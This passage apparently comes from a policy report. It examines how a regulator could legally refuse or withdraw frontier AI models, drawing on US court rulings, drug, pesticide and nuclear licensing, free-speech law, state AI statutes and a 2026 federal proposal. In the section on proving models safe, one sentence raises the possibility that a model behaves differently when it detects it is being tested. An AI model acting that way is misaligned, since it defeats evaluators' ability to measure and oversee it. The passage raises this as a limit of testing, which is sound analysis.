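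Under the 2026 proposal in the Federal Register (2026), the council would estimate the costs and benefits it reasonably could, using ranges where appropriate, and would also consider those it could not quantify. The costs would include harm to the company's ability to innovate and to US economic growth. The council would estimate the likelihood of distress numerically when possible, and otherwise use financial indicators and the history of companies that had failed. Because failures are unpredictable, it would not have to find that distress was reasonably likely.

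The council would also try to address a risky activity across the industry before designating any one company. An AI regulator with similar guidance would first consider whether a general safeguard, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would make a refusal unnecessary. The *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (July 2026), by CIGFO, a group of federal inspectors general, still described the changes as proposed.

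No company has received a designation in over a decade, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. A lack of political support seems to explain this record at least as well as the cost test does. The council designated no companies under the 2023 guidance, which had no such test, and the first Trump administration had released the remaining companies before the 2019 guidance existed.

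### What the losing agencies left out

In the Benzene case of 1980, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had not made the required finding that the danger was significant. It had cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had evidence that high exposure caused leukaemia, but little about exposure near the old limit. It reasoned that no level of a carcinogen was known to be safe, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage.

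Justice Stevens's lead opinion held that OSHA first had to show that workers more likely than not faced a significant risk under the old limit, though not that any particular worker would probably fall ill. Stevens suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death was clearly insignificant, while a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-1,000 chance significant. OSHA could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. It issued the same limit again in 1987, this time with numerical estimates of the risk.

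Stevens's examples concern the risk to one person, so they could mislead a judge about catastrophes. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills a million Americans, the average American's risk is only about 3 in a million, but the expected toll is 1,000 deaths. An AI regulator should therefore report the expected number of deaths as well as the risk to each person.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products and had plenty of evidence of danger. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, still overturned most of the ban. The law required the EPA to choose the least burdensome adequate measure, and the agency had not calculated the effects of milder restrictions. The court also found that the EPA had paid too little attention to the dangers of substitutes, such as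 brakes without asbestos that might work less well.

The court also objected to the cost. For three of the products, the EPA expected to spend $200 million to $300 million to save about seven lives. It had also relied on benefits after 2000 that it had not quantified. The judges said that unquantified benefits could decide a close case but could not outweigh a large measured shortfall. If an AI regulator's statute had similar wording, the invented refusal with a measured net cost of $2.6 billion would be hard to defend unless the regulator could give some idea of the value of lowering the risk of biological attack. The regulator would also have to consider whether users would switch to a foreign model with weaker safeguards.

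The EPA did not use the same power to ban another existing chemical before Congress changed the law in 2016. This is better evidence of official caution than most, though the agency also had other priorities and other laws. The 2016 amendments removed the requirement that the EPA choose the least burdensome regulation. The EPA now decides without considering cost whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk, then considers cost when it chooses the restrictions. In 2024 it used the amended law to ban chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported into the United States. Congress could separate the two decisions for AI as well. A developer's losses would then affect whether the regulator refused a model or required safeguards, but not whether it found the model dangerous.

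In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule that would have made companies include board candidates nominated by some shareholders in the voting materials they send out. The law required the SEC to consider efficiency, competition and capital formation, and the court found that the agency had "inconsistently and opportunistically framed the costs and benefits". The SEC had not estimated what companies would spend on opposing such candidates, although past contests offered some evidence, and it had relied on weak studies to claim that the rule would improve companies' performance.

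Critics think the court demanded too much. John Coates, a law professor at Harvard, has argued that numerical analyses of financial rules often amount to guesswork. But the court's complaint about inconsistency is fair, and it could easily apply to an AI regulator that dismissed a developer's sales forecast as speculative while accepting a much more speculative forecast of disaster.

In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled five to four against the EPA, which had left cost out of its decision to regulate mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. The law required the agency to regulate them if doing so was "appropriate and necessary". The EPA estimated that the regulation would cost $9.6 billion a year and that the measurable benefits of reducing the toxic emissions would be only $4 million to $6 million. Reductions in other pollutants were worth another $37 billion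 to $90 billion, but the EPA had not relied on them when it decided that regulation was appropriate.

In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), all nine justices thought the EPA had to consider cost at some point. The four dissenters thought it had done enough by considering cost later, when it set the emission limits. The majority did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis or a money value for every effect. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), by contrast, the Court held that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". A law that tells an AI regulator to refuse models when "appropriate" would therefore probably require it to consider forgone benefits, while a law that made safety the only test might not.

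### When an agency can act without a number

The Supreme Court gave agencies the most leeway in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing harmful into the environment. Nobody had yet built a permanent store, so the assumption was a prediction. The Court unanimously upheld it and said that a court should generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

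Supporters of AI regulation can cite that passage to defend a refusal, but the commission had used its expertise to treat a danger as negligible so that licensing could continue. An AI regulator that approved a model on the best available evidence could claim the same deference. The decision helps agencies that make scientific predictions, whichever way they decide. It helped the commission partly because the commission had discussed the uncertainty openly.

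In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), by contrast, an agency could not defend a value of zero. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had set fuel economy standards for light trucks without putting a dollar value on the reduction in carbon emissions, which it said was too uncertain because estimates varied widely. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the range of estimates did not include zero. The agency had also put a dollar value on other uncertain effects, such as traffic congestion.

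On this reasoning, an AI regulator could not count the extra losses a new model would cause hospitals as zero just because the estimates varied widely, or count a medical benefit as zero because nobody knew exactly how many patients would gain. The case also gives anyone challenging the EPA's 2026 turbine rule an obvious argument, because that rule put no monetary value on health.

*Investment Company Institute v. CFTC* (2013) is more helpful where an agency has no usable range. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had required some mutual funds that trade in derivatives to register and report information. Industry groups complained that the agency had not put a number on how much the information would help prevent a financial crisis. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule and said that the law does not require agencies "to measure the immeasurable". The CFTC had met its statutory duty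 to consider costs and benefits with an explanation in words.

The rule mostly required paperwork, so it is uncertain how far the decision would protect an agency that imposed much larger losses. Cass Sunstein has suggested that a rule costing $600 million could survive without a figure for its benefits if it reduced the risk of a financial crisis. The council later cited the decision to show that agencies need not weigh costs unless Congress tells them to, but Collyer thought this principle might not survive *Michigan v. EPA*. She did not question what the D.C. Circuit had said about measuring the immeasurable.

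Across these rulings, courts generally accept a description of a danger in place of a number when the agency explains why it has no number and how the danger would arise. They object when the agency ignored usable evidence. The wording of the statute also matters a great deal. OSHA lost the Benzene case and the EPA lost the asbestos case under laws that required "substantial evidence", which judges have sometimes treated as a stricter test than the usual one.

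### Loper Bright and later rulings

In the MetLife case, the council asked Collyer to defer to its view that Dodd-Frank, the 2010 law that created it, did not require it to consider cost. An AI regulator could no longer ask for such deference, because *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended Chevron deference in 2024. Judges would decide for themselves whether the regulator's statute made cost relevant. Congress could prevent the dispute by stating in the law whether the regulator must consider cost.

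Courts could apply the same scrutiny to the regulator's power to refuse models at all. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of ways to restrict dangerous AI, cites the major questions doctrine as one reason licensing would need a new Act of Congress. Under that doctrine, agencies need clear authority from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political importance.

Courts still defer to agencies on facts and predictions after *Loper Bright*. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies about how much detail an environmental review needs. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to let two companies sell flavoured liquids for e-cigarettes, and the companies said it had misled them about the evidence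 it wanted. The Court unanimously rejected that claim because the FDA's decisions were sufficiently consistent with its guidance. It left a lower court to decide whether it mattered that the FDA had called marketing plans important but had not examined the companies' plans.

The Supreme Court was less deferential to the agency in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024). The EPA had written a single plan for 23 states to reduce air pollution that drifted across state lines. The Court suspended the plan by five votes to four because it found that the agency had probably not explained well enough whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out. Similarly, if an AI regulator refused a model on the assumption that other governments would block it too, the regulator would need to say what it would do if they did not.

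### How often courts object to the economics

Nobody appears to have published a reliable figure for how often agencies lose because of their economic analysis. The 30 percent failure rate in the 2024 study of frontier AI rules covers challenged rules that failed for any reason, and the study's claim that economic analysis was seldom the cause is based on the impressions of two administrative lawyers. The first Trump administration lost roughly 80 to 90 percent of its cases, depending on the count, but many of those cases were about attempts to repeal or delay rules.

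In a 2015 article, Caroline Cecot and Kip Viscusi examined 38 court decisions involving cost-benefit analysis. They found that judges were willing to check an agency's assumptions and to object when it had left out important effects or hidden its methods. Because they chose cases that involved such an analysis, their sample cannot show how often it decides cases in general. Nearly all this evidence concerns rules, but an agency that refused a single model would face one developer with billions of dollars at stake and a strong reason to sue.

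As in Britain, people who think a regulator has done too little have fewer chances to sue than people who think it has done too much. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), US courts have presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action.

### Whether releasing a model is speech

A developer could also argue that a refusal violates the First Amendment, even if the regulator has no duty to count costs. If releasing a model is protected speech, the government must justify stopping it and may lose when the evidence is inconclusive. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California defended a ban on selling violent video games to children with studies that linked such games to aggression but did not show that the games caused it. The Supreme Court struck down the ban. It reasoned that the state bore the risk of uncertainty, so "ambiguous proof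 will not suffice".

Nobody knows whether the same rule would apply to an AI model. Mark and Scher, who work for organisations concerned with AI safety, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train and run models, because engineers also use them to communicate with each other. They think it probably does not protect the weights, which give instructions to a machine and cannot be read by humans. They also think the Amendment protects what people write with a model's help, but gives the model itself no right to speak.

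In the closest precedent, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule in the 1990s that required a licence to export an encryption program. A panel of appeals judges held in 1999 that the source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was unlawful. That ruling is not binding, because the court withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules.

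Those who favour strong speech protection for AI output worry about how officials would use the power to refuse a model. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that what a chatbot writes is speech rather than conduct, and that treating it that way is clearly better than letting the government decide which answers AI may give. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits. An official who disliked a model's political answers could call them a safety problem, and a cost-benefit analysis would not necessarily expose the motive.

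However, a regulator that refuses a model because it can break into hospital networks is objecting to what the model can do, regardless of the opinions it expresses. Mark and Scher point out that courts have upheld restrictions on software that defeats copy protection and on computer files for making untraceable guns. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the company's chatbot output was speech.

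If the First Amendment does apply, the outcome may depend on what the regulator tests. When a restriction is unrelated to the content of speech, the government must show that it serves an important interest and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. A restriction based on a test of hacking ability might fall under this standard. One based on whether a model will explain how to make a pathogen looks more like a restriction on content, which the government can justify only with a compelling interest and a narrowly designed measure.

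Mark and Scher think a refusal could pass even the stricter test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach designated terrorist groups how to resolve disputes peacefully. The government did not have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher consider help with biological weapons a similar danger, but expect that some judges would find a loss of control over AI too abstract. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court upheld a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the US market. The Court relied partly on officials' predictions of what China might do with users' data. Both cases suggest that judges will accept forecasts of harm to national security, even when free speech is at stake.

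A licensing system for protected speech would need clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a rule that the government must justify each denial. It is unclear whether model weights are speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any system that licenses them. These protections would help a regulator defend its decisions, but it might no longer be able to make the applicant prove that a product is safe, as many licensing laws do. A deadline for decisions would also limit how long the regulator could wait for a better test.

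### A checklist for the record

For a refusal to survive in court, an agency would need the following in its record before announcing the decision. The last row matters only if a court treats releasing a model as speech.

| What the record should contain | Ruling that shows why |
|---|---|
| The section of the statute that allows the agency to refuse a model | Loper Bright |
| Evidence that the danger is significant, including test results and the steps from the model's abilities to the harm | Benzene |
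| An estimate of how likely and how large the harm is, with a range, or an explanation of why no estimate is possible | MetLife, Center for Biological Diversity |
| An account of the forgone benefits, including those without a price | Michigan, Business Roundtable |
| Reasons why the lower risk is worth those losses, in words where numbers run out | Investment Company Institute |
| Reasons why safeguards, limited access or a shorter delay would not be enough | State Farm, Corrosion Proof Fittings |
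| What users would switch to, and how dangerous it is | Corrosion Proof Fittings |
| An explanation of any departure from the agency's own guidance | MetLife, Wages and White Lion |
| Answers to the developer's main objections, including what happens if a key assumption fails | Ohio |
| Clear standards, a prompt decision, and proof that would satisfy a judge who put the burden on the government | Brown, Humanitarian Law Project |

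## Who has to prove what under licensing laws

The statute behind a refusal determines what the regulator has to prove. Suppose a regulator tests whether a new model helps novices with a dangerous laboratory task. Of 40 novices who use the model, 12 succeed, and of 40 who have only a search engine, 8 succeed. The difference could easily be luck, but the results are also consistent with a model that more than doubles the success rate. The regulator can refuse the model on this evidence if the law makes the developer prove that it is safe, but must let it go on sale if the law makes the regulator prove that it is dangerous. A general duty to take costs into account would not change either outcome.

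### Drug approval

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. The company must show through adequate tests that the drug is safe for the use stated on its label, and must supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it works. The FDA does not have to show that the drug is harmful. If the results do not settle whether the drug is safe and works, the agency must refuse approval.

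Before 1962, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. When a company applied in 1960 to sell the sedative thalidomide, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the market by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly outside the United States. In 1962, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug works and to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling it.

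The FDA weighs a drug's health benefits against its health risks, so it approves cancer drugs with side effects it would never accept in a headache pill. It does not consider the drug's price or the sales a company loses while waiting for approval. An AI law that followed this pattern would count the patients a model might help but not the developer's revenue.

Patients also die when strict approval keeps useful drugs off the market. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the US market each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, and concluded that patients were worse off on balance. The law probably did not cause all of the fall, because drug research also became less productive in Britain over the same period.

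Evidence from the 1990s is more direct. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers in return for faster decisions. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster decisions had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000. In the same year, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before the FDA's new deadlines for decisions went on to have more safety problems than other drugs. An AI regulator could therefore probably speed up its decisions more safely by hiring staff than by setting tight deadlines.

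### How strict a drug trial should be

In a standard drug trial, a drug that does not work has at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing by luck. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what that limit should be if wrongly refusing a good drug also counts as a harm. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, the best limit was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, about ten times the standard. For prostate cancer it was 1.2 to 1.5 percent, which means the standard trial is too lenient for that disease.

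Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the calculation in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive*, an earlier version of the work. They measure harm on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). Approving a useless drug exposes each patient to side effects, which they rate at 0.07 for every drug. Refusing a drug that works leaves each patient with the disease, which they rate at 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They assume that half of the drugs entering trials work, and they also count the harm to patients during the trial and the harm from delay. The best trial has 1,027 patients in each group for pancreatic cancer and 2,414 for prostate cancer.

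Once a trial is over, these figures imply a simple rule. The regulator should refuse the drug if the chance that it does not work is greater than:

severity of the disease ÷ (severity of the disease + harm from side effects)

The break-even probability is 0.71 ÷ 0.78, or 91 percent, for pancreatic cancer, and 0.05 ÷ 0.12, or 42 percent, for prostate cancer. For an AI model, it is calculated in essentially the same way, with the forgone benefits in place of the disease and the catastrophe in place of the side effects. The method favours leniency only when going without the product is about as bad as the harm it might do, although the drug research is sometimes quoted as a case for lenient regulators.

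The comparison with the FDA is also rough. The agency has traditionally asked for two successful trials. If a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing each independent trial, only about 1 in 1,600 would pass both. The FDA may therefore have been stricter than the paper assumes. A commentary published by FEE, a free-market group, argues that the paper also understates the harm of caution by treating the supply of new drugs as fixed, although expensive trials discourage companies from developing them. That is plausible, but the commentary does not measure the effect.

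The calculation needs a starting probability that a drug works, which critics of such methods have long called subjective. A recent FDA draft on statistical methods treats such probabilities as information available before the study, according to *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026). An AI regulator could likewise start from the record of earlier models, although that record would be of little use for judging abilities no earlier model had.

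### Pesticides

The main US pesticide law also puts the burden of proof on the company, but it takes economic effects into account. The EPA may register a pesticide only if it will work without "unreasonable adverse effects" on people or the environment. The agency considers economic, social and environmental costs and benefits when deciding what is unreasonable, so the value of a saved harvest can justify some risk. The law also forbids the EPA to refuse a pesticide just because it isn't needed. An AI law with the same clause would stop a regulator from refusing a model just because similar ones were already on sale.

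A stricter standard applies to residues in food. Since 1996 the EPA has had to find a "reasonable certainty" that they will do no harm, and it can rarely take benefits into account. It must add a tenfold safety margin to protect children unless reliable data show that a smaller one is safe. This handles inconclusive evidence well, because missing data make the limit stricter and the company can get it relaxed by supplying them. An AI regulator could similarly limit a model's abilities or number of users until the developer finished the tests.

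Two appeals courts applied this standard in cases about chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that may harm children's brains. The EPA had left it on sale for years while it studied the evidence. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit ordered the agency to stop allowing residues in food unless it could find them safe, so uncertainty did not justify further delay. The EPA then ended all food uses. In 2023 the Eighth Circuit cancelled that decision because the agency had itself identified 11 crops on which the insecticide might be safe and had not properly considered keeping those uses. Even under a strict safety standard, a regulator can lose in court if it refuses every use without properly considering whether to allow some.

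The burden of proof has less force once a product is on sale. In 2013 the EPA told the maker of the weedkiller DCPA to supply more safety studies, including one on the thyroid glands of unborn babies. The agency did not get the thyroid study until 2022, and it suspended the product in August 2024, its first emergency suspension in almost 40 years. The company always had the legal burden of proving its product safe, yet it sold the weedkiller for a decade without the evidence. An AI law could avoid this by automatically suspending a developer's permission when it misses a deadline for test results.

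### Nuclear power in the United States and Britain

The US Atomic Energy Act requires reactors to provide "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and a company that wants a licence has to show that its reactor will do so. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. It may consider cost for improvements beyond that level. Under a rule the commission rewrote the next year, such an upgrade to an existing plant must substantially increase safety and be worth its cost.

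No single number defines "adequate protection", so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission largely decides the level of safety above which it can consider cost. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to rewrite its rules and to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, but only Congress can change the standard in the Atomic Energy Act.

Inconclusive evidence hurts an applicant much more than it hurts the owner of an existing plant. In January 2022 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected Oklo's application for a small reactor because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents. The commission did not find the design dangerous, and Oklo was free to apply again. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, the commission's staff proposed adding filters to the emergency vents of 31 existing US reactors similar to those at Fukushima. The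 staff conceded that the benefits they could quantify did not cover the cost, but made a qualitative case for an extra layer of protection. In 2013 the commissioners ordered stronger vents but not the filters.

British nuclear operators must reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". Since *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death, this has meant taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The operator has to make that argument in its safety case. If prosecuted, it must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The operator therefore usually has to pay for the precaution when the evidence is inconclusive.

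No statute says how large a gross disproportion is. As a starting point, nuclear inspectors have used figures from a public inquiry in the 1980s into the Sizewell B power station: a factor of about 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Suppose a precaution costs £50 million and prevents £10 million of expected harm. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, and so would a factor of 2, but a factor of 10 would require it. If an AI regulator applied a factor *g* to refusals, the break-even probability would become:

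p* = B / (g × e × L)

A factor of 10 lowers the threshold in the earlier worked example from 0.4 to 0.04 percent. The best argument for such a factor is that people tend to underestimate rare accidents. But money spent on a precaution at ten times its value could save more lives if spent elsewhere. A taskforce set up by the UK government complained in November 2025 that nuclear regulation had become too cautious. The test also fits precautions better than refusals, because it mainly compares a risk with the operator's own expense, while most of the loss from refusing an AI model may fall on its users.

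### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

The EU AI Act lets developers release a general-purpose model without the Commission's approval. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale harm to public health or security, but nobody has to check their work before release.

The Commission can act afterwards under Article 93. Where "necessary and appropriate", it may ask a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls this a "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may hold talks with the developer. If the developer promises adequate safeguards, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the case.

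These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have used them to remove a model by early December.

To defend a withdrawal in court, the Commission would have to show that it was proportionate. EU judges ask whether a measure can achieve its aim, whether a milder one would be enough, and whether the burden is out of proportion to the benefit. If a coding model could be used to attack hospital software, the Commission would need to explain why adding a filter or restricting access to vetted customers would not work.

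The Commission would not need conclusive proof of danger. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, even though scientists had not proved that its use made human infections harder to treat. The judges held that authorities may act before a risk is certain, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. They also described cost-benefit analysis as one form of the proportionality test, so a developer could raise forgone benefits in an EU court even if the Commission had no separate duty to weigh costs and benefits. Under this standard, the invented trial with 80 novices might justify a temporary restriction, but a recall would probably need more evidence.

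| Law | Who must prove what | Whether cost counts | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs | Company: the drug is safe and works | Health effects only | No approval |
| US pesticides | Company: no unreasonable harm | Yes, but rarely for food residues | No registration, though existing products may stay on sale |
| US nuclear | Applicant: adequate protection | Only for upgrades beyond that level | No licence, but often no upgrade either |
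| UK nuclear | Operator: further precautions would cost grossly too much | Yes, weighted towards safety | The operator takes the precaution |
| EU AI Act | Commission: withdrawal is necessary and proportionate | Yes, as part of proportionality | The model usually stays on sale |

### What the three state laws allow

The main US laws on frontier models, passed by California, New York and Illinois, give no official the power to refuse a model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*, a comparison published in October 2026, describes them as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In a safety framework, a developer explains how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it will do about them. The institute thinks mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

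New York nearly went further. In 2025 its legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment, which became law in March 2026, removed that ban. IAPP's *The new frontier* says the amendment brought New York "neatly into alignment with California".

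Illinois added a requirement of its own in July 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must pay an independent auditor to check each year that they comply with the law. The audits begin in 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California lawmakers cut their state's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

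Under these laws, a state has to prove that a developer broke a reporting duty or its own published commitments. A company that had promised not to release a model with a certain ability, and then released it, could face a fine. But the company writes the promise, and a $1 million fine is small compared with the $4 billion of revenue in the earlier invented example. A state could still ask a judge to stop a release under older law, such as public nuisance, but it would have to prove that the release was dangerous. The newer laws might help, since they make developers disclose test results and incidents that the state would otherwise never see.

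The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, would apply much the same approach nationwide, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*.

### Proposals for a power to block

That month the two leading US developers proposed different federal systems. OpenAI's would have outside evaluators examine models but would not let them block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed giving the government the power to block a release.

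In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they can carry passengers. He wants independent testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He had earlier supported only transparency laws, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew enough about the risks to write good rules. He now thinks the risks have arrived, and his main example is the threat to cybersecurity that Claude Mythos Preview revealed.

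Amodei describes the test in two ways. He writes in one sentence that the government should block or reverse a release if the model does not meet high safety standards, and in another that it should have the power to do so if the model is "determined" to present unacceptable risks. A model with inconclusive results stays off the market under the first wording but probably goes on sale under the second.

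The detailed proposal from Anthropic (2026) is closer to the second wording. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It sets out a list of options for lawmakers, under which an agency could act in four situations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required tests and reports.
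- The independent evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. One option would require the agency to go to court for each of these remedies. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could act at once, but its order would expire after a set period unless a judge upheld it. Another option would forbid the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

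With that last limit in place, the developer would have to prove that it had tested the model properly, but not that the model was safe. An honest evaluator who saw the trial of 80 novices would report that the model might help substantially or not at all. The proposal does not specify whether that counts as finding a significant risk. If it doesn't, the agency could not act, however worried its own scientists were. Much would depend on who chose the evaluator, and Anthropic suggests randomly assigning highly rated evaluators in important cases so that developers can't pick the most lenient. None of the four situations requires anyone to consider forgone benefits.

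Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes that accusation. It compares the plan to established drug companies writing approval rules so expensive that generic drugmakers could never enter the market. The revenue and spending thresholds partly answer this objection by exempting small companies, but a small company could then release a dangerous model without any of these checks.

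The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricted releases and export controls could concentrate control in a few companies and agencies while vulnerable computer systems stay unrepaired. Two days after Amodei's essay, the government used export controls against Anthropic. Rozenshtein then argued in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Congress should create a framework with "meaningful standards and a defined process".

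### Four ways to write a refusal standard

**The developer must prove that the model is safe.** Mark and Scher describe a system in which companies would have to demonstrate safety before they could train a model, publish its weights or sell access to it. This gives developers a strong reason to test their models, and it suits a danger that could be irreversible. The strongest objection is that nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe.

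A drug company only has to prove that a drug is safe for a stated use, and can test it on people with the relevant disease. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain reaction, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. By the same rule of thumb, a developer that ran 3 million test conversations without a dangerous answer could claim a rate below 1 in 1 million. At a billion conversations a day, that could still mean up to 1,000 dangerous answers a day. The tests might also miss new attacks, or the model might behave differently if it detected that it was being tested.

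A regulator that took the standard literally would have to refuse every capable new model. Older models that would also fail it would probably stay on sale, as old pesticides have, so the public might be left with less safe products. More likely, officials under pressure would start to call models safe when they meant safe enough, and nobody outside the agency could tell what level of risk they had accepted. A legislature can avoid both results by narrowing what the developer must prove, such as by requiring evidence that safeguards against a list of named dangers work to a stated level. The regulator would then need a separate power to deal with dangers not on the list.

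The regulator decides on safety before it considers cost. Congress chose this order for chemicals in 2016, after the EPA lost the asbestos case. If the same order applied to AI, the regulator would not consider a developer's sales forecast when deciding whether a model is dangerous.

Deciding whether a model is dangerous is hard to separate from comparing its costs and benefits, because many of its benefits are safety benefits. A model that finds software flaws may protect more hospitals than it endangers. If officials leave those benefits out of the first decision, they may call a model dangerous even though it makes the public safer. If they include them, they are already comparing costs and benefits. The law could have officials consider effects on life and health in the first decision and effects on income in the second, much as the FDA counts cured patients but ignores sales. Officials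 might still avoid finding a model dangerous if they knew the finding would lead to an expensive refusal.

**A refusal expires unless the regulator renews it.** This prevents a temporary ban from becoming permanent through neglect, and makes officials explain what they have learned. But if the agency runs out of staff or time, a dangerous model goes on sale without anyone approving it. The developer may also gain by withholding data until the deadline passes. Kelsey faced this problem with thalidomide, and solved it by treating an incomplete application as if the FDA's 60-day review period had not begun. An AI law could explicitly pause the deadline while the developer owes the regulator information.

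**The regulator publishes a break-even probability.** Everyone could then see how likely a catastrophe would have to be to justify the refusal, and in Britain the calculation would help to show that the regulator had considered growth. But if judges treated 0.4 percent as a legal threshold, the regulator would have to prove that the probability of catastrophe exceeded it, which no trial with 80 novices could do. Publishing the figure to explain refusals would then shift the burden of proof to the regulator. The law would need to say that the figure is part of the explanation and that the regulator does not have to prove a probability above it.

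A law could combine parts of all four. The developer would have to complete the tests for named dangers and show that its safeguards work. If the results were inconclusive, the regulator could delay the model for a limited time, but would have to consider milder measures and publish its reasoning. In the invented case, the delay could be long enough to repeat the trial with 300 novices in each group. If the success rates were again 30 and 20 percent, the model would probably be raising the success rate by between 3 and 17 percentage points, and luck alone would be unlikely to explain the difference.

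## The June 2026 US order that took two Anthropic models offline

The United States had no licensing law of this kind in June 2026, but its government forced two leading models offline about a day after officials heard a complaint about one of them. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under export control law. The department gave the company no reasons and does not appear to have published any estimate of the danger or the cost. Duties to count costs barely constrained the decision, which could mean that such duties are weak or that they lead governments to use less accountable methods.

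### The voluntary review of 2 June

President Trump signed Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It required officials to develop classified tests of hacking ability within 60 days and had the director of the National Security Agency decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before sharing it with other trusted partners.

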